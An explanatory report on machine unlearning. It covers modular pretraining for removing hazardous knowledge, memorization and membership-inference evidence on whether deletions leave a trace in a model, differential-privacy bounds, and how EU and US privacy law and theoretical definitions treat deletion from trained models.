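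A public version that really lacks the knowledge would be safer, but training a separate model for every group of users is expensive. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to produce several versions in one training run. The researchers add a small module for each restricted subject to every layer of a model. When the model trains on a virology paper, the virology module always learns from it, while the shared part of the model learns from it only some of the time. To make a version without virology, the developer switches that module off. The researchers tested this with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for private code.

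The results came close to those of models trained on filtered data, at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion weights. Five versions took a fifth as much training. When the team labelled only part of the restricted data, the modules removed the subjects far better than filtering did, which would help a developer who can't identify all of that data.

Switching off a module removes less knowledge when the remaining data cover much of the same material. In a test on children's stories, the team treated a few story topics as restricted. With the module for stories about deadlines switched off, the model predicted such stories about as well as an ordinary model that had completed 61% of its training. Filtering gave a similar figure, 65%. The team tested resistance to fine-tuning on only about half a million tokens, and expects a better-equipped attacker to recover some of the knowledge.

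Another approach adds private modules to an existing model. *Policy-Masked Private Experts* (2026) guarantees that these modules don't run for unauthorized users, as long as nobody compromises the system that runs the model. The guarantee doesn't cover knowledge already in the rest of the model, or approved users who pass the answers on.

### The ink case under each target

Suppose the developer has built four altered models and measured them. The numbers are invented but follow the pattern of the experiments.

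| Model | Ink questions correct | Dye chemistry correct | Ink text needed to restore 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the ink documents | 45% | 70% | 1,000 pages |
| Original with its ink answers suppressed | 25% | 69% | 50 pages |
| Retrained, with suppression during training | 35% | 68% | 10,000 pages |
| Original with a marker | 10%, mostly refusals | 66% | None, for someone who can insert the marker |

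Only the first model meets the standard of retraining equivalence. By Atil and colleagues' formula, the second is best, scoring 0.59 against 0.44 for the first, even though a forger could restore the knowledge with 50 pages. A developer who wanted the knowledge to be hard for the model to learn would choose the third.

Distributional unlearning rules out the second and fourth models because their training data still include all the ink documents. It can't distinguish between the first and third, which learned from the same edited data, because it doesn't depend on the suppression steps.

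The developer could insert the marker in the fourth model for the bank's chemists or give them the original model. Even with two versions, the developer must still decide what the public one should lack, and so still needs one of the other targets. Roland and colleagues chose a model trained on filtered data as the target, which is retraining equivalence with the restricted subject as the forget set.

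## Do privacy deletions need equivalence when an example left no detectable trace?

Retraining equivalence can be too weak a standard for hazardous knowledge, because the retrained model may still be dangerous. For privacy deletions, it may require work that doesn't change the model's behavior. If a model would have behaved the same without someone's record, it already matches a model retrained without that record. The company still has to delete the record from its database and from the training data for later models, but it may be able to leave the current model unchanged.

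### Why the original model may already qualify

An unlearning method can return the trained model unchanged, so that U(A(D), F, D) = A(D). This method meets the definition of equivalence whenever A(D) and A(R) are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable. The conclusion that some deletions need no further work therefore follows from the standard and isn't an objection to it.

The definition compares distributions of models, so the weights don't have to be identical. Retraining without one record would change almost every weight slightly, but so would retraining on the full data.

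Nobody can compare these distributions directly for a large model, so the argument relies on the memorization score, which measures how much an example helps a model predict that same example. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (Zhao, Kurmanji et al., 2024) argues that if the score is low, the original and retrained models make similar predictions on the example, so unlearning it is trivial or unnecessary. The weakest step in this argument is inferring something about the whole model from its prediction for one example.

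### How many examples a model memorizes

Measuring the scores directly would mean leaving out each example in turn and retraining many times, which takes millions of runs for a dataset of 50,000 images. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) reduced the number of runs by training each model on a random 70% of the data and, for each image, comparing the models trained on it with those that were not. Every run therefore contributed to every image's score. They still needed 2,000 runs for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and 4,000 each for CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 small images in 100 classes, and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

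About 32% of the ImageNet photographs had a memorization score of at least 0.3, and 18,099 of the CIFAR-100 images (36%) scored above 0.25. Memorization mattered much less in MNIST, where the digits vary little and each has many examples. Images with scores near zero were typical of their class, while those with scores near one were unusual, ambiguous or mislabelled.

Roughly two-thirds of the images in the two photographic datasets fell below these thresholds, but they may still have left a trace. Training on an image with a score of 0.2 still raises the model's chance of classifying it correctly by 20 percentage points.

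### What happened when researchers did nothing

Zhao and colleagues tested the argument on CIFAR-100 and on CIFAR-10, a similar dataset with ten classes. From each training set of 45,000 images, they chose three forget sets of 3,000: the images with the lowest memorization scores, the highest, and those closest to 0.5. For each forget set, they retrained a model without those images and compared it with the original model and with the results of several unlearning methods.

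Their measure of success multiplies three terms:

score = (1 − d_F) × (1 − d_R) × (1 − d_test),

where each d is the difference in accuracy between the model and the retrained one, on the forget set, the retain set and new test images. A perfect match scores 1. The table shows how the original model did with no unlearning at all.

| Dataset and forget set | Forget images the original model gets right | Forget images the retrained model gets right | Score for doing nothing |
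|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, low memorization | 100% | 99.7% | 0.988 |
| CIFAR-10, medium | 100% | 73.6% | 0.723 |
| CIFAR-10, high | 100% | 23.4% | 0.231 |
| CIFAR-100, low memorization | 100% | 99.9% | 0.983 |
| CIFAR-100, medium | 99.8% | 52.6% | 0.516 |
| CIFAR-100, high | 99.9% | 2.6% | 0.026 |

For the least memorized images, leaving the original model unchanged scored about as well as the best unlearning methods, and some methods did worse. One method, which trains the model to give random labels to the images it is meant to forget, scored 0.709 on CIFAR-10 because the resulting model classified only 87% of them correctly, while a retrained model would get nearly all of them right. For the most memorized images, however, the original model was very different from the retrained one.

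*Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based methods* (Baluta, Lamblin and colleagues, 2024) reports similar harm in a model that translates between English and German. Using gradient ascent to remove ordinary sentence pairs quickly reduced translation quality. Removing text unlike the rest of the data took more steps but hardly affected quality. Retraining without a few ordinary sentences would not have caused this loss, so for such sentences an untouched model may be closer to a retrained one than a model altered by a crude unlearning method.

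Real deletion requests are likely to mix typical and unusual records, so Zhao and colleagues built a CIFAR-10 forget set with 1,000 images from each of three levels of memorization. They left the least memorized images alone and used a different method for each of the other two groups. This scored 0.965, compared with 0.849 for the best single method applied to the whole set at once. Much of the gain came from handling the groups separately, since using one method on each group in turn scored 0.937.

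These scores compare average accuracies, so they could miss differences that cancel out. When Zhao and colleagues compared individual predictions on CIFAR-10, the original model and the one retrained without the least memorized images disagreed in 3.6% of cases. Two models retrained on the same data would also disagree sometimes, so some of this disagreement is probably due to chance.

### Looking for training text in language models

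Developers usually train image classifiers on each image many times, but they often train large language models on most of their text only once. Membership inference attacks on these language models have often done little better than guessing, but many were weak. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tried a much stronger attack.

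The attacker trains many reference models on random halves of a pool of text, so about half of them have seen any given text. For each text, the attacker measures how well the models in each group predict it, then checks which group the target model's prediction resembles more. Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 reference models and used 128 of them for most attacks. The models had between 10 million and 1 billion weights.

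The measure of success was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the attack ranks a random training text above a random unseen one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. For models that had seen each text once, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699, with no steady relation to model size. The attack clearly did better than guessing, so the texts had, on average, left a weak trace.

The results for individual texts were unstable. The attack identified many training texts as training data only about half the time. Its success rate on a text had an average standard deviation of 14 percentage points, so the result for a text could easily change if the developer trained the model again with the examples in a different order. Even among the 1,000 texts that the attack ranked as most likely to be training data for a model with 140 million weights, 287 were not in the training data.

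Detecting a text is also different from recovering it. Hayes and colleagues gave the model the first 50 tokens of each of those 713 texts and calculated how likely it was to produce the next 50. For the easiest text, an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of getting those next 50 tokens.

Repetition made the attack more effective. When the team trained a small model twice on half the data instead of once on all of it, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744. In another experiment, it rose from 0.573 after one pass through the data to 0.797 after ten. Longer texts were easier to detect, as were texts the model saw late in training. The attack also worked better on larger models trained on the same amount of data. The case for doing nothing is therefore stronger for a web page that the model saw once, early in training, than for a customer record that appears in several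 copies.

A newer audit shows that a well-informed observer can detect much more. Sarmasarkar and colleagues assume that the auditor knows the model's starting weights and the order of the training data. They divide the possible forget examples into batches, train on a random half of the batches, and then unlearn that half. The auditor then guesses which batches the model had seen. If many of the guesses are right, ε can't be small.

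On CIFAR-100 and a collection of Shakespeare's text, methods with proven guarantees passed this audit, which found only very small lower bounds on ε. For methods without guarantees, the audit often showed that ε was above 50 or 60. One of these methods just trains the model further on the retain set, so an unchanged model would probably do no better. The auditor has unusual knowledge and guesses about whole batches, which makes this a much harder test than most outsiders could run. But it shows that someone with the company's training records may easily detect a trace that a customer can't.

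### When training guarantees the result in advance

If a model is trained with differential privacy, the argument can be proved. The model already meets the (ε, δ) bound after a single deletion, however unusual the record, so the company doesn't need to test for a trace.

For several deletions, imagine removing the records one at a time. With δ = 0, each removal can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, so after k removals

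Pr(A(D) ∈ T) ≤ e^(kε) · Pr(A(R) ∈ T).

The table shows what this allows when ε = 0.1 per record. The last column gives the highest probability an outcome could have in the original model if its probability after retraining is 0.5%.

| Records deleted | Total ε | Factor e^(kε) | Highest probability in the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.55% |
| 10 | 1 | 2.72 | 1.4% |
| 50 | 5 | 148 | 74% |
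| 100 | 10 | 22,026 | Almost 100% |

After 50 deletions, the guarantee no longer rules out a large effect. An outcome that almost never happens with a retrained model could be the usual one with the original. This is the worst case, and the true effect of 50 ordinary deletions may be tiny.

If δ is above zero, it grows too, because each step adds another δ and multiplies the earlier ones. With ε = 0.1, 50 deletions multiply δ by about 1,400, so a δ of 0.000001 becomes about 0.0014.

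The same arithmetic applies to one person with many records. If a customer has 50 photographs in the dataset and the guarantee covers each photograph separately, deleting that one customer brings the total ε to 5. To keep the total at 0.1, a company would need ε = 0.002 per photograph.

Such strong guarantees usually make a model less accurate. Feldman and Zhang argue that this happens because memorizing unusual examples helps a model recognise similar ones later. Removing the 32% of ImageNet photographs with the highest memorization scores reduced accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number at random reduced it by 2.6. They warn that limiting memorization does the most harm to groups with few examples in the data.

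### What a failed test can show

Without such a guarantee, the company has to rely on tests, and a test that finds nothing may have missed something. Baluta and colleagues express this mathematically. Let a test assign each model a number between 0 and 1. The true ε (with δ = 0) is then the largest value, over all possible tests, of

|log(average result for the unlearned model) − log(average result for the retrained model)|.

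Any single test therefore gives only a lower limit on ε. Suppose an attack classifies 52% of the models trained on a record, and 50% of the models not trained on it, as having been trained on it. Then ε is at least log(0.52/0.50), or about 0.04. A better attack might give 90% and 30%, which would put ε at at least about 1.1.

Small effects are also hard to measure. Suppose a company trains 100 models with a record and 100 without it, then compares the rate of some outcome in the two groups. If both rates are near 50%, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points from chance alone, so a real effect of 5 points could easily go unnoticed. Reducing the standard deviation to 1 point would take about 5,000 models of each kind.

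One could reply that strong attacks seem to approach a limit. In Hayes and colleagues' experiments, going from one reference model to eight raised the attack's AUC by 13.3%, but going from 128 to 256 raised it by only 0.2%. More reference models would therefore not help this attack much, though a different attack might do better.

The objection also applies to every unlearning method without a proven guarantee. A company that runs such a method and reports a failed attack has no more proof of deletion than a company that reports the same failed attack on an untouched model.

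### A few exposed people

The average privacy risk can look low even when a few people are badly exposed. In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) attacked classifiers that had each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images. At a threshold that wrongly flagged only one in 10,000 unseen images as training data, the attack still identified 1.5% of the training images.

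That means about 375 correct identifications among 25,000 training images, with only two or three false accusations among the 25,000 others. If the attack had to guess for all the remaining training images, its AUC would be only

0.015 × 1 + 0.985 × 0.5 ≈ 0.51.

Someone who saw only the average would conclude that the attack had failed, although an attacker could be nearly certain about 375 images.

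Carlini and colleagues suggest that the people whose privacy is most at risk may be the most likely to ask for deletion. A patient with a rare disease has a good reason to want their record removed, and the record is unusual enough that the model may have memorized it. The average risk could therefore be much lower across a hospital's whole dataset than across the records patients ask it to delete.

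The company can respond by testing the records in each request instead of relying on an average. It would still have to deal with the unstable verdicts that Hayes and colleagues found for individual records.

### Effects on other predictions

A low memorization score is not enough for Triantafillou and colleagues, who also require the example to have little influence on predictions for others.

Feldman and Zhang looked for such influence. In ImageNet, they found 1,641 pairs in which a memorized training image raised the model's accuracy on a particular test image by at least 15 percentage points. These pairs included 2.9% of the test images, most of which were paired with only one training image. In CIFAR-100, removing the influential training images lowered accuracy on the affected test images from 72% to 45%, but lowered accuracy on the whole test set only from 76% to 74%.

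The strongest effects almost always came from near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. A person's photograph in the training data may therefore change how the model classifies their other photographs, or those of a relative who stood beside them. Equivalence requires the company to remove this influence too.

These pairs included only memorized training images, so they don't show how often an image with a low memorization score has a large effect on others. In a separate experiment that retrained only a network's final layer, Feldman and Zhang found 457 influential pairs, though only 38 training images had memorization scores above 0.25. This suggests that an image can be influential without being memorized, but they also found that retraining only the final layer gives poor estimates of influence. The full method estimates both memorization and influence from the same training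 runs, so a company that measures memorization this way can also measure influence.

### Small traces in large groups

A thousand records that each have almost no effect on a model can have a large effect together, and the bounds in differential privacy allow for this. A company that processes deletions one at a time might find each one harmless and miss their combined effect. It should therefore compare the original model with one retrained without any of the records deleted so far, not just without the latest.

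Zhao and colleagues removed 3,000 images at once, or 6.7% of the training set, and the retrained models still got at least 99.7% of the least memorized images right. The small effects did not add up to much, which is somewhat reassuring, but the remaining images presumably included many similar ones. If everyone with a particular disease withdrew from a medical dataset, the model would have no data left to learn about that disease, even if no single patient's record had mattered.

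### Deletions that expose other people

Carlini and colleagues show in their main experiment that deletion can also put other people at risk. They used 200,000 trained models to measure how easily an attack could identify each CIFAR-10 image. They then removed the 5,000 most exposed images and trained new models on the remaining 45,000.

The cautious attack recognised 0.6% of the training images. If the risk to the other images had stayed the same, it would have recognised about 0.1%, a fifteenth of the original 1.5%. In a random half of 45,000 images, 0.6% is about 135 identifications and 0.1% is about 22. Carlini and colleagues call this rise in risk the privacy onion effect, because removing one layer of exposed examples reveals another.

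The team ruled out chance because two independent sets of 100,000 models gave almost identical risk scores. They also ruled out duplicates, since the effect remained after they removed them. Their results suggest that some images become unusual only when more unusual ones are gone. For example, a photograph of an odd-looking lorry may be safe while the dataset has several odder ones, but stand out once those are removed.

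The effect complicates the choice between retraining and doing nothing. If the most exposed people ask for deletion and the company retrains, the new model may expose people who were safe before. Keeping the old model avoids this but leaves the people who asked exposed. Exact unlearning would reproduce the new risk, since equivalence to a retrained model does not guarantee privacy for the people who remain.

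However, the effect is not a reason to process deletions of ordinary examples. When Carlini and colleagues removed 5,000 random images, or the 5,000 that were hardest to identify, the attack worked about as well as before. But a record that was safe in one model may be exposed in the next, so the company has to test again after it retrains instead of relying on old measurements.

### The cost of finding out

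A company has to measure examples' effects to know which ones it can ignore, and this can take far longer than retraining. *Scalability of memorization-based machine unlearning* (Zhao and Triantafillou, 2024) compares the time needed to compute full memorization scores with the time needed for several faster estimates. Its timings imply that computing a full set of scores took about as long as 940 retraining runs for CIFAR-10 and 3,300 for CIFAR-100.

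The best fast estimate of memorization averages the model's confidence in the right answer for each example over training. Examples that the model learns early and easily tend to have low memorization scores. Computing this estimate took 17% as long as retraining on CIFAR-10 and 8% as long on CIFAR-100. Its rank correlation with the full scores was −0.80 on CIFAR-10 and −0.91 on CIFAR-100, so it usually puts examples in roughly the right order but will misjudge some.

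The company can use this estimate only if it recorded the model's confidence during the original training. Zhao and Triantafillou also tested an estimate that can be made afterwards, by training the finished model a little on new data and finding the examples whose predictions change. This also took little compute, but the correlations were only 0.67 and 0.62. The confidence estimate has no obvious equivalent for a language model that sees each text once, since there are no repeated passes to average over. The second estimate doesn't need repeated passes, but Zhao and Triantafillou tested it only on image classifiers.

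A company can use one set of measurements for many deletion requests, because the set covers every example in the dataset. *SoK*, a survey of research on memorization (Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis, 2023), recommends estimates based on retraining when a developer has the resources for them. It reports that influence functions, a popular mathematical shortcut, often poorly match the actual effect of leaving an example out, especially in large networks.

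### When a company can leave the model alone

A company has the strongest case for leaving a model unchanged after a deletion request if it trained the model with differential privacy. It would have to show that the guarantee covers everything a person contributed, and keep a running total of deletions. If it allows a total ε of 1 and each record has an ε of 0.1, it can leave the model unchanged for ten deletions but must retrain or use another proven method before the eleventh.

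For other models, the case depends on evidence about the particular records. The company would have to show that:

- a strong attack, with the access that outsiders really have, cannot identify the records in the request;
- the records have little effect on the model's other predictions, especially about the same person or their relatives;
- both results hold for all the records deleted since the model was trained, taken together.

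To measure this directly, the company would have to train models without the deleted records, but once it had a good retrained model, it could use that one instead. For a large model, it would more likely test smaller models on similar data and check the actual model for signs that it had memorized the records. These tests can show that a harmful trace is unlikely, but they can't rule one out. Whether such evidence satisfies the law is a separate question.

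The evidence is most convincing for material that the model saw once and that closely resembles many other examples. It is much weaker for unusual records, repeated records and large groups of related people. A company could therefore sort its deletion requests, as Zhao and colleagues sorted their images, and reserve the compute-intensive methods for records that its tests flag or that it can't test reliably.

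## What do privacy law and theory ask for besides retraining?

European law has no settled rule on how deletion requests apply to trained models. A company that leaves its model unchanged after a request, or only hides some of the model's answers, may still have done what the law requires. Computer scientists have also proposed definitions of deletion that differ from retraining equivalence.

### The right to erasure

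Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right to have an organisation erase their personal data. This right applies if, for example, they withdraw the consent the organisation relied on, or if the organisation processed the data unlawfully. There are exceptions for some research and for data that the organisation has a legal duty to keep.

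The right to erasure in Article 17 of the GDPR clearly covers a record in a database. Bogen and colleagues note that machine learning researchers often assume it also covers any model trained on the record, but that this is still debated. The GDPR applies only to information about identifiable people, so the answer depends largely on whether a model contains such information. Millions of records jointly shaped the model's weights, which suggests that the weights don't contain information about any one person. But a model that can output someone's address must contain the address in some form. If Article 17 covered every model, one request might require a company to erase a model built on thousands of other people's data, which Bogen and colleagues consider an extreme reading.

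### When a model counts as anonymous

In September 2024, the Irish privacy regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, whether a model trained on personal data can itself count as personal data. The regulators had no common position. The EDPB answered in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that it depends on the model. Personal information may remain "absorbed" in the weights even if nobody designed the model to reveal it.

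A model counts as anonymous under the GDPR if, for every person in the training data, there is only an insignificant risk of someone extracting their personal data directly from the model or obtaining it through queries, deliberately or by accident. Regulators have to consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to get the data. If a model passes, the GDPR doesn't apply to running it, so Article 17 presumably gives nobody a right to have it changed. Some models can't pass, such as one fine-tuned to mimic a particular person's voice.

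The company has to document its case. Regulators can consider how it selected and cleaned the data, whether it used differential privacy, and how well the model resists known attacks. They may expect more testing of a public model than of one that only employees can use. The EDPB warns that passing such tests is evidence of resistance only to the attacks tested. The same limit applies to tests for leftover traces of a record.

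Equivalence to retraining is neither necessary nor sufficient for anonymity. Retraining doesn't protect the people whose records remain, so a retrained model may not be anonymous. Conversely, an unchanged model may be anonymous even if an expert could distinguish it from a retrained one by some harmless difference. Anonymity must also hold for every person, so a low average risk isn't enough.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, a draft from July 2026, would update the general criteria behind this test. Data would safely count as anonymous if nobody could isolate one person's record, link it to other data about them, or infer information about them. If any of these were possible, the data would need closer analysis. Following the ruling by the EU's highest court in *EDPS v SRB*, the draft also treats the same data as personal for one organisation and anonymous for another that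 has no realistic way to identify anyone.

For models, this could mean that a chatbot is personal data for the developer, who has the weights and training records, but not for a customer who can only send it prompts. Publishing the weights would probably remove this distinction, because the draft counts data as personal if the holder is likely to pass it to someone who can identify people. The EDPB also recommends repeating the assessment periodically, since identification tends to get easier.

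The law may also change. Captain Compliance's *EDPB Draft Guidelines on Anonymization and AI Web Scraping Spotlight Re-Identification Risks* reports that EU institutions were still negotiating reforms to the GDPR's core concepts when the draft guidelines appeared.

### Erasing the model or hiding its answers

If a company trained a model on personal data unlawfully, EU regulators can order it to erase that data or, where that isn't possible, the whole dataset or the model itself. The order must be proportionate, and the European Data Protection Board says regulators may consider whether the company could remedy the violation in another way, such as by retraining. European guidance therefore treats retraining as one possible remedy and doesn't define erasure in terms of it.

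American regulators have ordered companies to delete models, a remedy known as algorithmic disgorgement. In 2021, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered the photo app company Everalbum to delete face recognition models it had developed with users' photos. The agency alleged that Everalbum had kept the photos of people who deactivated their accounts, despite promising to delete them.

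Deleting a model removes the combined influence of all the records without anyone having to measure that influence. It also stops a company from profiting from data it should not have used. But the company loses everything the model learned lawfully from other people's data, and deletion does not affect copies that outsiders have already downloaded.

The EU's Court of Justice accepted a much narrower remedy in a 2019 case about Google's search engine. Google had to stop showing certain links when someone in the EU searched for a person's name, but the web pages stayed online. Bogen and colleagues point out that the court did not necessarily require Google to delete the information from its underlying storage, or to hide the links in versions of the search engine for other parts of the world.

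On the same day, in *GC and Others*, the court ruled on especially sensitive data, such as information about health or political opinions, which the GDPR generally prohibits organisations from processing. The court held that the ban applies to a search engine only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". In practice, the search engine has to act after the person makes a request.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), another draft from July 2026, would allow some AI developers to rely on similar reasoning if they collect sensitive data by accident. They would have to try to filter it out beforehand, delete any they find in the dataset, test the model for leaks and block answers that reveal it. The EDPB acknowledges that developers can't easily delete personal data from a trained model today. It expects them to consider unlearning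 in the longer term, and says methods that could guarantee deletion might replace output filters or retraining.

Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), a post on a law firm's blog, objects that a filter only hides the data, while the weights still contain it. A search engine can reliably remove a link for one person, but a model has no single link to remove. The difference is serious because a filter that blocks a name may miss a nickname or a description. However, removing a link was also an incomplete remedy, since people could still find the page in other ways. Whether hiding is enough depends on why the person asked for deletion.

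### Three reasons to ask for deletion

Suppose a woman named Nadia wrote about her epilepsy on a public forum under her own name. A company trained a chatbot on her posts and on her sister's blog, which mentions the diagnosis once. Anyone who asks the chatbot can now learn that Nadia has epilepsy.

Nadia might want the company to stop using her words. She might want to keep her diagnosis secret from people who don't already know it. Or she might only want the chatbot to stop telling people. Each response by the company serves these interests differently:

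| What the company does | Stops using her posts | Keeps the diagnosis secret | Stops displaying it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrains without her posts | Yes | Not if the model learns it from the blog | Not if the model learns it from the blog |
| Filters the chatbot's answers | No | Only from users who can't get round the filter | Mostly |
| Deletes the posts but leaves the model alone | Only in future models | No | No |

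Retraining suits the first interest best. Legally, Nadia would probably be objecting to the use of her data rather than withdrawing consent, because the EDPB expects most companies that collect data from the web to rely on a legal basis other than consent. Either way, she wants the use to stop. Bogen and colleagues suggest that hiding outputs may be irrelevant to someone with this complaint. Like Mary the smoker, she may have no complaint about inferences from data that other people agreed to share.

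The company would still have to decide which documents are hers, because other forum members may have quoted her posts. Removing the blog as well would better protect the secret, but the blog belongs to her sister.

A filter serves the third interest and costs much less than retraining. But the company may have to keep Nadia's name and diagnosis on file so that the filter can recognise answers about her, which conflicts with a request to erase them. Neither retraining nor a filter hides the diagnosis from people who have read the forum.

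Most training examples leave little or no detectable trace in a model. If the chatbot had never picked up anything about Nadia, the last row would look different. Doing nothing would then protect her secret and keep the chatbot from revealing it. Whether doing nothing would also end the use of her posts is partly a moral question. Even if the company said the posts made no difference to its product, Nadia could object that it had no right to train on them.

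### Deletion as confidentiality

Theorists have tried to define what a company owes someone like Nadia when it does more than train a model. In 2020, Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan proposed a definition that covers any service that handles personal data. Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten*, call it deletion-as-confidentiality. It compares two worlds, one in which Nadia uses a service and later deletes her data, and one in which she never uses it. Two things together must be nearly indistinguishable between these worlds:

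- everything that other people saw, before and after the deletion;
- everything that the company stores afterwards.

Retraining equivalence covers only the model that remains after deletion. If someone saved the old chatbot's answers, they could compare them with the retrained chatbot's and see that Nadia's diagnosis was gone. Even perfect retraining would fail this definition, because the saved answers would not have existed if Nadia had never posted.

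This is a stronger guarantee than retraining gives, and some services can't provide it. A private storage service can meet the definition because nobody else ever sees the files. A public forum can't meet it once other members have read the posts Nadia later deletes, so it would have to keep every post secret from the start, including those whose authors never ask for deletion.

### Deletion as control

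Cohen and colleagues propose deletion-as-control to allow for such services. A company may use Nadia's data freely until she asks it to stop. After that, the company's stored data and future behaviour may depend on her data only through the effects her data has already had on other people.

The definition requires the company's final state to have a plausible explanation that leaves Nadia out. Let R be the random choices the company made while it dealt with Nadia and everyone else, and let s be its state after her deletion. Now replay the messages that everyone else sent, without Nadia, using some other random choices R′. Call the resulting state s′. The company meets the definition if there is a method of choosing R′, whatever Nadia and the others do, such that

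R′ is (ε, δ)-indistinguishable from R, and

s′ = s with probability at least 1 − δ.

Suppose another forum member, Bob, copied Nadia's post into one of his own. When she deletes hers, the forum may keep Bob's copy, because the replay includes everything Bob sent. But if the forum numbers posts in order, Nadia's might be number 1 and Bob's number 2. After the deletion, the missing number 1 reveals that someone else had posted, whereas in the replay Bob's post would be number 1. To avoid this, the forum must store posts in a way that depends only on its current contents, a property called history independence. Cohen and colleagues show that the usual definitions of machine unlearning are closely related to this property, with the retrained model in place of the current contents.

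A company that trains with differential privacy gets control with almost no extra work. Suppose it publishes a single number instead of a model. It counts the forum members with epilepsy, adds random noise, publishes the result and destroys the list. There are 41 such members including Nadia, and the noise is +3, so it publishes 44. Without Nadia the count would be 40, and noise of +4 would give the same result. If the probability of the noise falls by a factor of e^ε with each step away from zero and ε = 0.1, then +4 is about 90% as likely as +3. The company would therefore be almost as likely to publish 44 without her, so it doesn't have to change the number.

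By the same reasoning, a company that trains a model once with differential privacy and then destroys the dataset can ignore deletion requests. A company that keeps updating its model needs a stricter form of differential privacy that also protects its internal records over time. In both cases, deletion takes no extra work, but training with differential privacy makes the model less accurate.

Control is a weaker guarantee than it may seem. Nadia can make the forum delete her post, but Bob's copy can still reveal her diagnosis. The definition would also let the company pass her posts to many others just before she deletes them, and it would no longer cover the consequences once she had deleted them. It protects her say over what she contributed, so it suits the first of her three interests much better than the second.

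Suppose 1,000 people contribute to a model trained with differential privacy and all later ask for deletion. The company can keep the model unchanged and still meet the definition of control for each person, because each person's replay includes what the other 999 originally sent. Retraining equivalence would require a model trained on no data. Cohen and colleagues note that history independence would force the company to change any useful model after enough deletions. Control is therefore a considerably weaker promise for a group that wants to withdraw its data together, such as the patients at one hospital.

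### What the attacker can see

Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan (2025), in *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms*, also weaken the usual standard. They argue that this standard protects against an unrealistically strong attacker, who knows every record in the retain set and can work out what retraining would have produced. If a company discarded most of those records without using them, an attacker can't steal them from its system.

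Their definition protects against an attacker who sees everything the system stores after a deletion. Write I(D, F) for that stored information after the system trains on D and deletes F. For every dataset D, there must be a subset D′, chosen without knowing who will ask for deletion, such that for every possible forget set F and every set T of outcomes,

Pr(I(D, F) ∈ T) ≤ e^ε · Pr(I(D′ without F, nothing deleted) ∈ T) + δ,

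and the same holds with the two probabilities exchanged. In other words, the system has to look as if it had trained on D′ without F in the first place. If D′ is all of D and the attacker sees only the model, this becomes the usual definition, so retraining equivalence is a special case.

An earlier example showed that unlearning can be impossible for a learner that keeps only the smallest number in its dataset. The same example shows what the change achieves. Suppose the learner now stores the two smallest numbers and uses the smaller one as its model. When it trains on {5, 6, 9}, it stores 5 and 6 and discards 9, so D′ is {5, 6}.

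| Deleted | Numbers still stored | Model after deletion | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 and 6 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 and 6 | None | None | 9 |

The last row violates retraining equivalence because the system no longer has the 9 that retraining would use. It meets the new definition because training on D′ without 5 and 6 also leaves nothing. The system retains nothing of either number, but the model is useless.

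Deletion is cheap when a learner relies on few examples. Suppose a company collects a million records, trains on a random 1,000 and discards the rest. If 50 people chosen at random ask for deletion, the probability that none of their records is among the 1,000 is

0.999^50 ≈ 0.95.

The company would then have nothing to change. If one of the 1,000 did ask, the company could retrain on the other 999. The usual definition doesn't allow this, because retraining from scratch would draw a new sample of 1,000. For linear classifiers, Lu and colleagues also give an exact method whose storage grows more slowly than the dataset. They cite a proof that exact unlearning of such classifiers under the usual definition requires storing the entire dataset.

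Lu and colleagues argue that this does not weaken the promise to people who delete their data. They prove that the stored subset reveals no more about the deleted records than the full retain set would, since it is part of the retain set. But they assume that someone who sees the retain set also knows which of its records the system had selected, and that selection can depend on a deleted record.

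Suppose a learner stores the smallest number in its dataset and one other, which is the second smallest if the smallest is odd and the largest if it is even. From {5, 6, 9} it stores 5 and 6, and from {4, 6, 9} it stores 4 and 9. Deleting the smallest number leaves 6 in the first case and 9 in the second. This learner meets the new definition exactly, yet an attacker who knows that the other numbers were 6 and 9 can tell whether the deleted number was odd or even. The retain set would not reveal this, because it is {6, 9} in both cases. Choosing the stored records at random avoids the problem, although a system with 999 records instead of the usual 1,000 still reveals that somebody asked for deletion.

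The assumption about the attacker also fits some kinds of data better than others. Outsiders can't easily obtain patient records that a hospital has destroyed. But if a company collected its data from public websites, as in Nadia's case, an attacker may be able to collect much of it again, which makes the stronger attacker more realistic.

The definition would help little with large language models as long as they learn from nearly all of their training data and their developers keep that data. D′ would then be almost the whole dataset, and the developer would again have to match a retrained model.
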